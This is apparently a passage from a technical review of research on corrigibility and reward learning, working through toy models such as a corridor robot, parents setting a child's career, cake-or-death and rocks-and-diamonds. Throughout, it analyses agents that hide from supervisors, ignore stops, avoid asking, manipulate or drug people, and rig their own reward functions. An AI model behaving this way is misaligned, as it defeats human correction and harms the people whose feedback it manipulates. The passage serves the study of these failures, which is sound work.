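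| Short corridor in view, a stop costs 1 and the robot may resume | 5.50 | 8.92 | 9.69 |
| Short corridor in view, a stop is free and binds | 6.00 | 9.06 | 9.33 |
| Short corridor in view, a stop is free and the robot may resume | 6.00 | 9.06 | 9.80 |

At p = 0.95, removing the penalty for being stopped is enough to make the robot choose to stay in view again. A stop would lower its confidence to about 0.68, at which point it would choose the long corridor anyway, so it loses nothing by having to obey. At p = 0.99, the robot does better unseen even without the penalty, because a stop would lower its confidence only to about 0.92. The short corridor would then still be worth 8.3 to the robot, but obeying the stop would leave it with 4.

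When stops lose the robot nothing and it may resume afterwards, it never does worse by being seen than by hiding from its supervisor, as Good's theorem requires. But at p = 0.99 the robot would resume after every stop. It has no reason to hide because the supervisor cannot change the robot's behavior.

### Learning from people and deferring to them

Neth (2025) makes the distinction between learning and deferring explicit in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Both give the agent new information, but an agent that defers also gives up the option of going ahead after a refusal. Good's theorem covers only learning, where the agent keeps all its options.

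In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. There is a 90 per cent chance that Alice would like the booking, in which case its average value is 45. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, slightly more than booking without asking.

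Now suppose that with probability ε Alice's answer does not reflect what she wants, perhaps because she is deceiving herself or Rob mishears her. The value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so once ε is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better to book without asking. At ε = 2 per cent, Rob would book even after a "no" if it were allowed to. Alice would probably dislike the hotel, but a roughly 16 per cent chance of gaining 45 on average outweighs a roughly 84 per cent chance of losing 5.

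Neth thinks this undermines much of the approach's appeal. Designers hoped that an agent uncertain about people's preferences would defer to them, so that nobody would need to write down the right reward function. If people's answers can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its prior beliefs about their preferences, and those are presumably as hard to get right as the reward function. One objection is that an agent with good reason to expect a mistaken "no" is right not to ask. Neth accepts this for an agent with a reasonable prior, but an agent with a strange prior would reason the same way.

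Another objection is that such cases may be rare. Neth replies that a single failure to defer could do irreversible harm, and that people often give misleading signals about what they want. The hotel example shows only that deference can fail. How often it fails depends on how confident the agent is, how often its supervisor errs and how bad a needless refusal would be.

### Agents that do not value evidence

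Good's proof also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and is certain that it will go on doing both. Neth doubts that real systems will meet these conditions. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real system can at best approximate it. If an agent gives any probability to updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it maximises expected utility by refusing free information. Designers may also want an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such an agent may refuse evidence because it could be misleading. These results show that Good's conclusion has exceptions, but they don't show that ordinary stops and pushes are among them.

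Observing something can also change the value of the options. Schwarz gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can find out beforehand who the villain is. The information is free, but it spoils the novel. Neth raises a similar worry about asking people for approval, since Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants. Rob could then have a reason to make her preferences easier to satisfy.

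Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and an observer can place the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the observer can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those three are even, so the observer will think the position is probably even, when it is odd. At every other position, the observer will also think the wrong answer is more likely. If the observer can pay 60 cents for a bet on "odd" or "even" that returns a dollar if it wins, they will therefore pick the losing bet after looking, and they can foresee this.

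The theorem fails here because the possible pieces of evidence overlap, so the observer cannot tell exactly which one they received. Philosophers disagree about whether perception works like this. A robot that records every sensor reading exactly should be less prone to this problem, because its readings do not overlap.

### When the agent misunderstands its supervisor

Good's theorem concerns the expected value of evidence under the agent's own beliefs. An agent with the wrong likelihood model can therefore welcome corrections from which it learns the wrong thing, or avoid corrections that would help it.

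Suppose the corridor robot believes that its supervisor stops it half the time, whatever the residents think. It then learns nothing from a stop, and the short corridor in view appears to be worth 10p − 3.5, which is below the best unseen option at every p. At p = 0.8, the robot hides because it values going in view at 4.5 and staying unseen at 6. With the right likelihood model, it would have valued going in view at 7.78. A robot that makes the opposite mistake of believing that its supervisor never errs prefers to be seen at every p from about 0.14 up to 1, but it treats each needless stop as proof that the residents mind.

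*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how such errors affect a robot's willingness to follow orders. In its model, a person gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The person knows how much each feature of an action matters, and the robot has to infer this from the orders. Milli and colleagues measure the robot's *obedience*, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, which is the extra reward it expects compared with following every order.

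If the robot's model is correct, the optimal robot never expects to do worse than one that always obeys. It follows every order only if the person never makes mistakes. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, the robot followed fewer orders as it learned, until it followed only the ones that were best for the person. When the person was less reliable, the robot took longer to learn but eventually gained more from disobeying. Milli and colleagues think some disobedience is desirable. For example, a self-driving car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident.

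The results change when the robot's model leaves out features that the person cares about, because the robot then cannot explain some sensible orders and attributes them to human error. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, and still eventually reached the greatest possible advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

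They also found a reason to prefer a simpler robot to the optimal Bayesian one. The simpler robot picks the feature weights that make the person's orders most probable, without using prior beliefs. Unlike the Bayesian robot, it acts the same even if it is wrong about how reliable the person is. If the size of the weights is limited, it also follows the person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice.

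Milli and colleagues turned this property into a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and counts how many it would have refused if each had been the first. If the count is more than a few, its model probably lacks a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, the check improved the performance of robots with missing features without making robots with complete models perform worse.

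The robots in this model can disregard orders, so they would gain nothing by hiding from them. But if the person could enforce an order with a stop button, a robot that wrongly attributed the order to human error would have a reason to hide. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) likewise lists a misspecified reward model and a belief that people may act suboptimally among the reasons uncertainty about reward can fail to make a system accept correction.

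### Wrong assumptions about what people could have done

A robot can also be wrong about the options its supervisor had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Freedman, Shah and Dragan give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. Similarly, a robot may assume its supervisor could have told it to slow down when they had only a stop button. It may then interpret a stop as a rejection of going slowly.

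Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across four small gridworlds containing lava. They sorted the mistakes a robot could make about the person's options into five types and ran 24 cases of each. The median loss of reward was zero for every type, so the mistake often made no difference to the robot's route. They also proved that some mistakes do no harm on average, provided that the person would give the same demonstration under the real options as under those the robot assumes, and that the robot is as likely to assume too many options as to make the corresponding mistake of assuming too few.

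Losses were much larger when the robot wrongly assumed the person could give the best demonstration and also did not know about some of the person's options. The mean loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 and roughly zero for the two most similar types of mistake, and the worst single loss was 24.7. In some of these cases, the person chose the better of two bad routes, but it was the worst of all the routes the robot considered, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long trip through lava.

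Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options and could check with the person when a choice looks implausible. Their experiments used simulated demonstrations and mostly random sets of options, so we do not know whether stops and pushes would give similar results.

### Corrections that the agent ignores

A direct learner does not learn from a correction that it judges uninformative. Everitt and colleagues note that this is harmless if the correction is a mistake, but that an agent with a wrong likelihood model may misjudge which corrections are mistakes. More experience does not solve this problem, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn from data how corrections relate to it. The designer has to specify that relationship. A likelihood model that assumes people are noisily rational also does not describe corrections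 that the agent has tampered with.

A robot may at least be able to detect that its model cannot explain a correction. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) considers a person who pushes a robot arm to keep a cup near the table, when the arm's model has no feature for distance from the table. An ordinary learner would attribute the push to whichever of its known features fit best, and learn something false. In the paper's method, the arm estimates β, the reliability of the person's choices, together with the feature weights. If no set of weights explains the push well, the estimate of β falls and the arm learns less from the push.

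This protects the arm from false lessons but teaches it nothing about the table. It may also make the arm value further corrections less, which matters if corrections take time. The check by Milli and colleagues has the opposite effect, because a robot that cannot explain its orders keeps obeying them.

The two approaches also differ on how rich a robot's model should be. Milli and colleagues found that extra features made their robots more obedient. But Bobu and colleagues warn that a more expressive model can more easily fit any single correction, even when it lacks the feature the person cares about. The robot may then need many varied corrections to detect that a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues tested their own method only on motion-planning tasks with few features.

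Everitt and colleagues propose a safeguard in case the learning process goes wrong. People would be able to replace the process, and the agent would be designed to plan without considering possible replacements. If the agent began to ignore valid corrections, people could switch it to a process that outputs the current implemented reward function. The agent's willingness to accept the switch would come from this extra design choice, not from the value of information.

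### When the agent wants too much information

Direct learning leaves the agent with an incentive to make corrections more informative. This is often welcome, as when a robot asks a sensible question to learn its task. But the same incentive leads the agent in the earlier example to forcefully interrogate its user. Even if the learning process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the agent can discover the intended reward function but not steer what it will learn, the agent may still use harmful means to learn faster.

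In the corridor example, we can calculate this incentive. At p = 0.5, a robot that knew for certain whether the residents minded would earn 10 half the time and 4 the other half, or 7 on average. Going in view of the supervisor is worth 5.5. The robot would therefore gain 1.5 from any method that gave it a certain answer at once, such as blocking the supervisor's way until they replied. It would use that method unless it expected the harm to outweigh that gain.

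One reply is that the intended reward function covers everything people care about, including not being harassed for answers. A Bayesian learner that knows this will weigh the harm of harassing people against the benefit of getting their answers. But the learner may not know this yet, or its prior may give the harm too little weight. In either case, it would have to cause some of the harm to find out how much it matters to people.

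Greater confidence would also weaken the robot's incentive to press people for answers. At p = 0.99, a certain answer would be worth only 0.14 more to the robot than its best unseen route. But at that level the robot already prefers to hide from a supervisor whose stop orders it must obey. A designer who reduces the pressure on people by making the robot more confident therefore also gives it less reason to accept their corrections.

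## Learners whose goal is set by the feedback they receive

A Bayesian learner treats whether the residents mind the robot as a fact that it can learn more or less about but cannot change. Other designs turn feedback directly into a goal. If the user says "clean the kitchen", the agent's reward function will reward a clean kitchen, and a different answer would have produced a different reward function. Such an agent can change its goal by changing what the user says, or by never asking.

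*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses these agents mathematically. "Online" means that the agent learns its reward function while pursuing it, so it can affect the feedback that determines how it is scored.

### How a history determines the reward function

In this model, the agent takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each one. The complete sequence of actions and observations is the *history*, h. The *environment*, μ, sets the probability of each observation, and the agent has a prior ξ over the possible environments. A *learning process*, ρ, is a rule that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) after each complete history. This definition is broad enough to cover both an agent that asks its programmer what to do and one that writes a reward function on a piece of paper and then follows it.

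The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ P(h | π, ξ) · Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The agent's actions affect this value in two ways. They change what happens, and they also change which reward function rates what happens. An agent can therefore score well by achieving a difficult goal or by ending up with an easy one.

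### Cake or death

Stuart Armstrong described an early version of the problem in a 2012 forum post, *Cake, or death!* An agent considers two utility functions equally likely to be correct. One gives a point for each cake the agent bakes, and the other gives a point for each death it causes. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which is better. Asking loses it no points, and the answer establishes which utility function is correct.

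Suppose the agent rates its future actions by its present, evenly divided values. If it asks, it will bake one cake half the time, which it now values at 0.5, and cause three deaths half the time, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. Without asking, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. A designer can fix this by having the agent rate each outcome by the values it will hold after hearing the answer. Asking is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the agent asks.

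But the fix does not help if the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leaves the agent's values evenly divided, so three deaths are still worth 1.5, and the agent avoids asking. A Bayesian learner that trusted the programmer and could predict the answer would already have changed its beliefs, but this agent changes its values only when it hears the answer. The discussion of a later post, *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, compares this to a child who takes a cookie without asking his mother because he knows she would forbid it.

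An agent that does ask can still influence the answer. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, suggests that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or use leading questions. He proposes a condition to prevent this, which he calls conservation of expected ethics:

E[P(u is correct) | a] = P(u is correct)

for every utility function u and every action a. Ordinary Bayesian beliefs have a similar property, since anyone who expects to become more confident of something should be more confident already. Under this condition, a question may still move the agent from 50 per cent to certainty, but the agent cannot predict in which direction.

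### A child with two parents

Armstrong and colleagues apply the same idea to a child who can ask either the mother or the father whether to become a banker or a doctor. The answer fixes the child's reward function. The banker function R_B is worth 10 and the doctor function R_D is worth 1, because bankers are assumed to earn their rewards more easily. In an earlier version, *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, the agent chose whether to ask one of a hundred people called Harry, who would answer "cake", or one called Gertrude, who would answer "death".

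There are four possible environments, depending on what each parent would say. The cases below all use the same rule to turn answers into reward functions and differ only in the child's prior over the parents' answers.

Suppose the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then chooses a reward function by choosing a parent, and does best by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call a process like this *riggable*. To define the term, they average the reward functions that could result from a history, weighting each by its probability:

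e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R

A process is *unriggable* if, from every partial history k that the agent might have reached, the expected value of this average,

Σ P(h | k, π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable. Everitt and colleagues' term for a similar property is a feedback tampering incentive.

Now suppose all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, the expected reward function is half R_B and half R_D, so the process is unriggable. With only these two actions, the process is unriggable exactly when the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely. If the child thought the mother would say "banker" with probability 0.6 and the father with probability 0.4, asking the mother would be worth 6.4 and asking the father 4.6.

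A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every history and every reward function

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

where the sum runs over environments. The right-hand side describes Bayesian learning. The agent uses the history to work out which environment it is in, and each environment already has its own reward functions. The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree, with both answers equally likely. Asking either parent then simply reveals which of the two worlds the child lives in.

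The process with four equally likely combinations does not meet this condition. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child there who asks the mother becomes certain of R_B, so η must assign R_B to that environment. But a child there who asks the father becomes certain of R_D, so η must assign R_D to the same environment, and it cannot assign both. When the parents disagree, there is no fact about the right career for the child to discover, so the choice of parent determines which career the child concludes is right.

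| Child's prior over the answers | Expected function after asking the mother | Expected function after asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | R_B | R_D | Riggable |
| All four combinations equally likely | Half R_B, half R_D | Half R_B, half R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Parents agree, both answers equally likely | Half R_B, half R_D | Half R_B, half R_D | Uninfluenceable |

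Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, guessed that in an uninfluenceable process the agent's decision has no effect on the reward function in any individual case, while unriggability requires only that the effects average out to zero. He suggested this distinction in a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*.

### Refusing to ask and asking for no reason

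To see what learners do under these priors, Armstrong and colleagues set the example on a grid four squares wide and three high. A robot starts with the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Money for a banker is directly north, and a stethoscope for a doctor is directly south. Entering a parent's square counts as asking, and the first answer fixes the reward function. Until then, the robot's reward function is half R_B and half R_D. The money is worth 10 under R_B, the stethoscope is worth 1 under R_D, and every move subtracts 0.1 under both. The episode ends when the robot reaches either object or hits a wall.

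The researchers trained the robots by Q-learning and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. They compared the standard agent with a *counterfactual* agent, which takes the correct reward function to be whatever the mother would say. They also used the mother's answer to determine both agents' true scores. The standard agent's nominal score is the one its own learning process gives it.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Nominal score | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
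|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, both answers equally likely | Asks the father, obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent doesn't ask either of them. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope takes three moves and earns a reward of 0.7. If the robot asks nobody, the money is worth half of 10, which leaves 4.9 after one move. Under the reward function that either parent would have given it, the robot has achieved nothing and lost 0.1. With a penalty of 0.1 per move, it would ask only if the stethoscope were worth more than 5.2. Whether it asks therefore depends on how much harder the doctor's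 goal is, and it would have asked if the two goals were equally easy.

On the grid, the process can be riggable even when the parents agree, because the robot can choose to ask nobody. In the simpler example, the child had to ask someone, so a child certain that both parents would say "doctor" could not have changed the outcome.

When the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the robot makes the opposite mistake. It walks to the mother and back before taking the money and scores 9.5, although going straight north would have earned 9.9 under R_B. It makes the detour because the money counts in full only after the mother has said "banker", even if the robot already knows she would say it.

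If the four combinations are equally likely, the robot asks the father because he is closer. It earns 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", or 5.2 on average. By the mother's standard, it pursues the wrong career half the time, so its true score averages 2.45. This result depends on treating the mother as the authority, and if the researchers had chosen the father instead, the same behaviour would have had an average true score of 5.2. The experiment shows that whose answer sets the robot's goal can depend on which parent is closer.

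Saying that these robots "know" the answer is a simplification, because Q-learning does not model the parents. The robot learns only from repeated episodes, and in the first set-up every parent it visited said "doctor". A learner can therefore come to avoid questions without reasoning about the people who would answer them. But the grid has only 12 squares, a parent's answer never depends on when or how the robot asks, and Armstrong and colleagues chose the rewards to make the problems visible. The experiments show that the definitions predict what a simple learner does, but not how common such behaviour would be in larger systems.

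### Losing under every reward function

The robot's detour to the mother loses 0.4 under both R_B and R_D. Armstrong and colleagues say that such an agent *sacrifices reward with certainty*, meaning that another policy would do better under every reward function the agent might end up with.

A comment on an earlier post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, describes a more disturbing case, in which an agent can give a person heroin or ask them first. Its designers have made asking always score 2 more than not asking. If the agent gives the drug without asking, it sees the person's ecstatic expression and adopts a reward function under which giving is worth 5 and asking 7. If it asks, the person refuses, and it adopts a function under which giving is worth −1 and asking 1.

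| | Function adopted after giving the drug | Function adopted after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | 5 | −1 |
| Ask first | 7 | 1 |

Asking scores higher than giving the drug in both columns. But giving the drug leads to the top left cell, which scores 5, while asking leads to the bottom right cell, which scores 1, so the agent gives the drug. The designers' bonus for asking doesn't prevent this, because it is smaller than the gain from adopting the more favourable function.

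Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises the value of an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Because its actions cannot change the expected reward function, it has nothing to gain by accepting a certain loss. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some *relabelling* of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another, preserving weighted averages, and leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

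The proof constructs a table like the one above. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, a and b, lead to different expected reward functions. The relabelling makes b score 1 more than a under every function. It also sets the scores so that a gets 1 under the function expected after a, while b gets 0 under the function expected after b. The agent therefore chooses a, although b is better whichever function applies.

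Under this theorem, a riggable process can still be harmless with its actual rewards. If banking and medicine were equally rewarding and the parents equally far away, the robot would have no reason to prefer either parent. But a riggable process depends on such coincidences for its safety. A designer who changes the rewards, perhaps to correct a different fault, may create a new reason to manipulate the feedback.

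The words "with certainty" matter because sensible learning can look wasteful when judged by one reward function at a time. Suppose the robot's parents agree, but it does not know on what. If it asks the father and obeys him, it averages 4.7 under R_B and 0.2 under R_D. Picking north or south at random averages 4.9 and 0.4, which is better under both. Asking is still right because it leads the robot to the money when R_B is correct and to the stethoscope when R_D is. By the correct function, asking averages 5.2 and random choice only 2.65.

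### Why an unriggable process can still go wrong

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable learning process. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the reward function for a white win with the one for a black win, without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the functions and loses on purpose.

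Unriggability constrains only the average reward function. The swap changes whether the reward function suits the agent's circumstances, which also affects the agent's score.

Armstrong had found a similar gap in his own condition in 2015. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that making cakes or making deaths is right. It can make three of whichever is easier or one of the other, and it will learn which is easier before it acts. It expects to score 1.5. If a reliable person is about to tell it that the harder option is right, the probability that cake is right stays at one half, as the condition requires. But after hearing this, the agent can expect to score only 1, so it gains by avoiding the person. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition to require that it also hold given any fact about the world, such as which option is easier.

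An unriggable process can also become riggable when the agent learns something new. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives the example of a robot that finds a diary belonging to one of its parents. If the robot initially considered every combination of the parents' answers equally likely, a diary suggesting that the father favours medicine makes one kind of disagreement more likely than the other. The robot can then make "banker" more likely by asking the mother. If the parents always agreed, the robot would learn as much about one as about the other from the diary, and the choice of parent still would not matter.

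Whether an agent can influence the process that sets its goal also depends on the agent's abilities. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for admitting users to a private part of a forum if they know the password. The process is uninfluenceable as long as the bot can only check passwords or ask for them. But if the bot can send users any message, it can increase its reward by revealing the password while appearing to ask for it.

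### How the two conditions are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian learner's expected belief after an observation equals its belief before it, whatever the learner does to get the observation. So if the reward function depends only on the environment, the expected reward function is the same under every policy.

The converse holds in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history. This may require a larger set of environments, but the probabilities of the agent's observations stay the same. Since a policy's value depends only on those probabilities and the expected reward functions, both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

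*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has already decided which career the robot should have. The ghost possesses whichever parent the robot asks and gives its own answer. Suppose the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, and all four combinations of the parents' answers were equally likely in the original case. The robot then hears "banker" half the time from either parent, with or without the ghost, so no experience could tell it which case it is in. But with the ghost, the robot is discovering a fact about the right career that was settled before it asked.

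Armstrong and colleagues' construction for this example keeps the four environments but invents new reward functions. If both parents would say "banker", the function is 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D. If both would say "doctor", it is 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B, and if they disagree, it is 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D. A child who hears "banker" from the mother considers it equally likely that the father would agree or disagree, so the two possible functions average to R_B, as they should. But the first function penalises success as a doctor, which nobody intended.

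The equivalence therefore offers less protection than it may seem to. The chess process is unriggable, so it must have an uninfluenceable equivalent. We can construct one by supposing that a hidden fact determines in advance which colour ought to win. If white ought to win, the coin lands heads when the agent leaves its reward functions alone and tails when it swaps them, and if black ought to win, the coin does the reverse. The agent can now only discover its reward function, not influence it, yet it still swaps and loses on purpose. The process counts as uninfluenceable only because we have assumed a coin whose result depends on the agent's choice. *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the theorem may require "impossible" environments of this kind. A designer who wants real protection has to check that the facts the reward depends on exist and are the ones people care about.

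### Which facts the agent learns

Researchers who favour Bayesian learners may think none of this concerns them. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable agents*, an earlier post on the same idea, imagines them replying that a learning process should of course depend only on the initial state of the world. Direct learning meets this condition.

But a design can have a prior and a rule for updating it without being Bayesian in this sense. An agent may start by giving equal probability to two goals, cake and death, and then adopt whichever its programmer names. This looks like updating, but it is riggable. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* considers a robot that can deliver to a person's home or office and uses more energy on the trip to the office. If the designer defines the right destination as the one the person names when asked, the robot gains by making the person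 say "home". If the right destination is instead the one the person wants, the robot learns nothing by forcing an answer, as long as its likelihood model accounts for forced answers.

An agent can sometimes rig a careful method of learning its goal even when it could not influence a careless one. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with the puzzle of two guards, one of whom always lies while the other tells the truth. One agent asks a guard at random and takes the answer as its goal. Another first works out which guard is truthful, and adopts that guard's answer only once it is certain. The second method seems more sensible, but it is riggable, because the agent can stop just short of certainty if it expects an inconvenient answer, or take control of the truthful guard before asking. The first method is uninfluenceable because it offers no such opportunity, but half the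 time the agent asks the liar and adopts the wrong goal.

Even an agent with a fixed reward function may have a reason to manipulate people. A commenter on the same post imagines an agent whose reward function counts its human teacher's smiles. The agent can't change this function, so the learning process is unriggable, but it can raise its score by giving the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The commenter concludes that the mathematical property of unriggability doesn't guarantee what the name suggests, and would add constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. The example is consistent with the theorems, which concern how the agent gets its reward function, but it shows that a designer also has to examine what the function rewards, for instance with a causal influence diagram.

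People's wishes can also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose reward functions shift over time, partly in response to an AI system's actions. The same event may then be good by a person's earlier values and bad by their later ones. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each one either may permit undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. An uninfluenceable learning process would have to learn a fixed fact, such as what the person wanted on a certain date, and would then ignore any later change of mind.

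### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent gets its reward function from an envelope. If it has to maximise the function that somebody put there an hour ago, it cannot affect what that function is. If it has to maximise the function that will be there an hour from now, it can write its own. Their method has the agent maximise the function that somebody *would have* written an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

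In general, the designer chooses a default policy, π₀, and the agent's reward function is the one that the original process would have produced under that policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

The right-hand side contains the default policy but not the policy the agent follows, so in a given environment the agent's actions do not affect the probability of any reward function.

The default policy on the grid was to go three squares east, to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats her answer as correct. When it knows what she would say, it acts on that answer without asking, so it neither avoids the question nor makes a pointless trip. When it does not know, it looks for the best evidence of what she would say. If the parents always agree, it asks the father, because he is nearer and his answer reveals hers.

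If the parents may disagree, the counterfactual agent has to walk to the mother, and scores 5.0 instead of the standard agent's nominal 5.2. A larger drawback is that the agent has to know what would have happened. On the grid, the mother gives the same answer no matter when the robot arrives. Real people respond to what an agent has already done, so the agent would have to predict what they would have said otherwise. A poor model of people would lead it to the wrong goal. The designer must also choose a good default policy, because one that consults a badly informed person gives the agent a goal based on bad information.

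The default policy also limits what a correction can achieve. Suppose a supervisor stops a robot because it has done something nobody foresaw. If the default was never to switch the robot on, the stop would not have happened under the default, so the robot can use it only as evidence of what people would have said about its goal. The method thus prevents the robot from changing its goal, but it also prevents the supervisor from changing it directly.

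Armstrong and colleagues describe a second method, which makes a learning process unriggable by adding a compensating term to the reward function after each action. Suppose one action guarantees the reward function R, while another leaves an even chance of R or R′. If the first action is the default, then after the second action the method replaces R with 1.5 R − 0.5 R′, and R′ with 0.5 R + 0.5 R′. These average to R, so the agent can no longer shift the expected reward function. But 1.5 R − 0.5 R′ rewards the agent for scoring badly on R′, which may measure something people value.

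### Changing the process while the agent runs

Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants an uninfluenceable process must therefore decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as a "parent" and as "asking". This is a serious limitation because people often correct an agent when its designers have failed to foresee something. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

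Researchers still recommend that agents learn during use, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proposes this as one remedy for badly specified initial reward functions. The designer could give feedback after seeing the agent act, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn from the environment what the designer wants. These are advantages over a fixed function that nobody can repair. But if the designer's answers define the goal instead of providing evidence about it, the agent may gain by choosing which questions to ask. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticises a 2025 proposal to compute an agent's reward from its interactions with its user and environment. The post predicts that such an agent would cooperate only while cooperation served its own interests.

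The comment that describes the heroin case also includes a simpler option. The agent could choose each action using its current estimate of the reward function and update that estimate only after seeing the result. It would then not choose an action because doing so would lead to a more favourable reward function later. Armstrong replied that the current estimate itself depends on the agent's earlier actions.

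## Agents that plan for their own correction and agents that ignore it

An agent that judges each action by its current reward function gains nothing by adopting an easier goal later. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 designed a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. He had the program judge possible futures by its current reward function.

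A correction changes what an agent will do afterwards, and the agent may or may not account for that when it plans. An agent that does may resist the correction, while one that plans as though no correction were coming has no reason to resist but also cannot prepare for it. This distinction applies whether a correction changes the agent's reward function or a supervisor overrides its actions.

### Rocks, diamonds and a changeable reward function

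In the gridworld of rocks and diamonds, the agent's reward at each step is

d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

where d and r are settings that can each be 1 or −1. People want d = 1 and r = −1, but the agent starts with the reverse. Visiting the user's square corrects both settings, and stepping on a setting's own square flips it.

Let S_t be the state at time t and Θ_t the settings in force at that time. A standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises

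Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

so it scores each future state by the settings that will be in force by then. An agent that judges by its current reward function maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_now)

instead. Such an agent can end up undoing its own work. It may push rocks into the goal area for a while, receive a correction, and then clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, or TI. A *TI-considering* agent allows for it when planning, and predicts that after a correction it will act on the new settings. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as though it would always act on the present ones.

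Suppose one rock and one diamond are within reach, and only the final contents of the goal area count. If the TI-considering agent stays away from the user, it will deliver the rock, which it now values at 1. If it visits the user, it will later deliver the diamond, which it now values at −1. If it sets both d and r to 1, it will deliver both objects, for a total of 0 by its current values. It therefore does best by staying away from the user and leaving d and r unchanged. The TI-ignoring agent expects to deliver the rock in all three cases, so it has no preference among them. The standard agent can score 1 whether or not it visits the user, but it scores 2 if it first sets both d and r to 1.

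| Agent | Settings that score future states | Settings it expects to act on later | Behaviour in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Those in force at the time | Those in force at the time | Makes both settings 1, collects rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Present ones | Those in force at the time | Avoids the user and the settings, gathers rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Present ones | Present ones | Neither avoids the user nor changes the settings, gathers diamonds |

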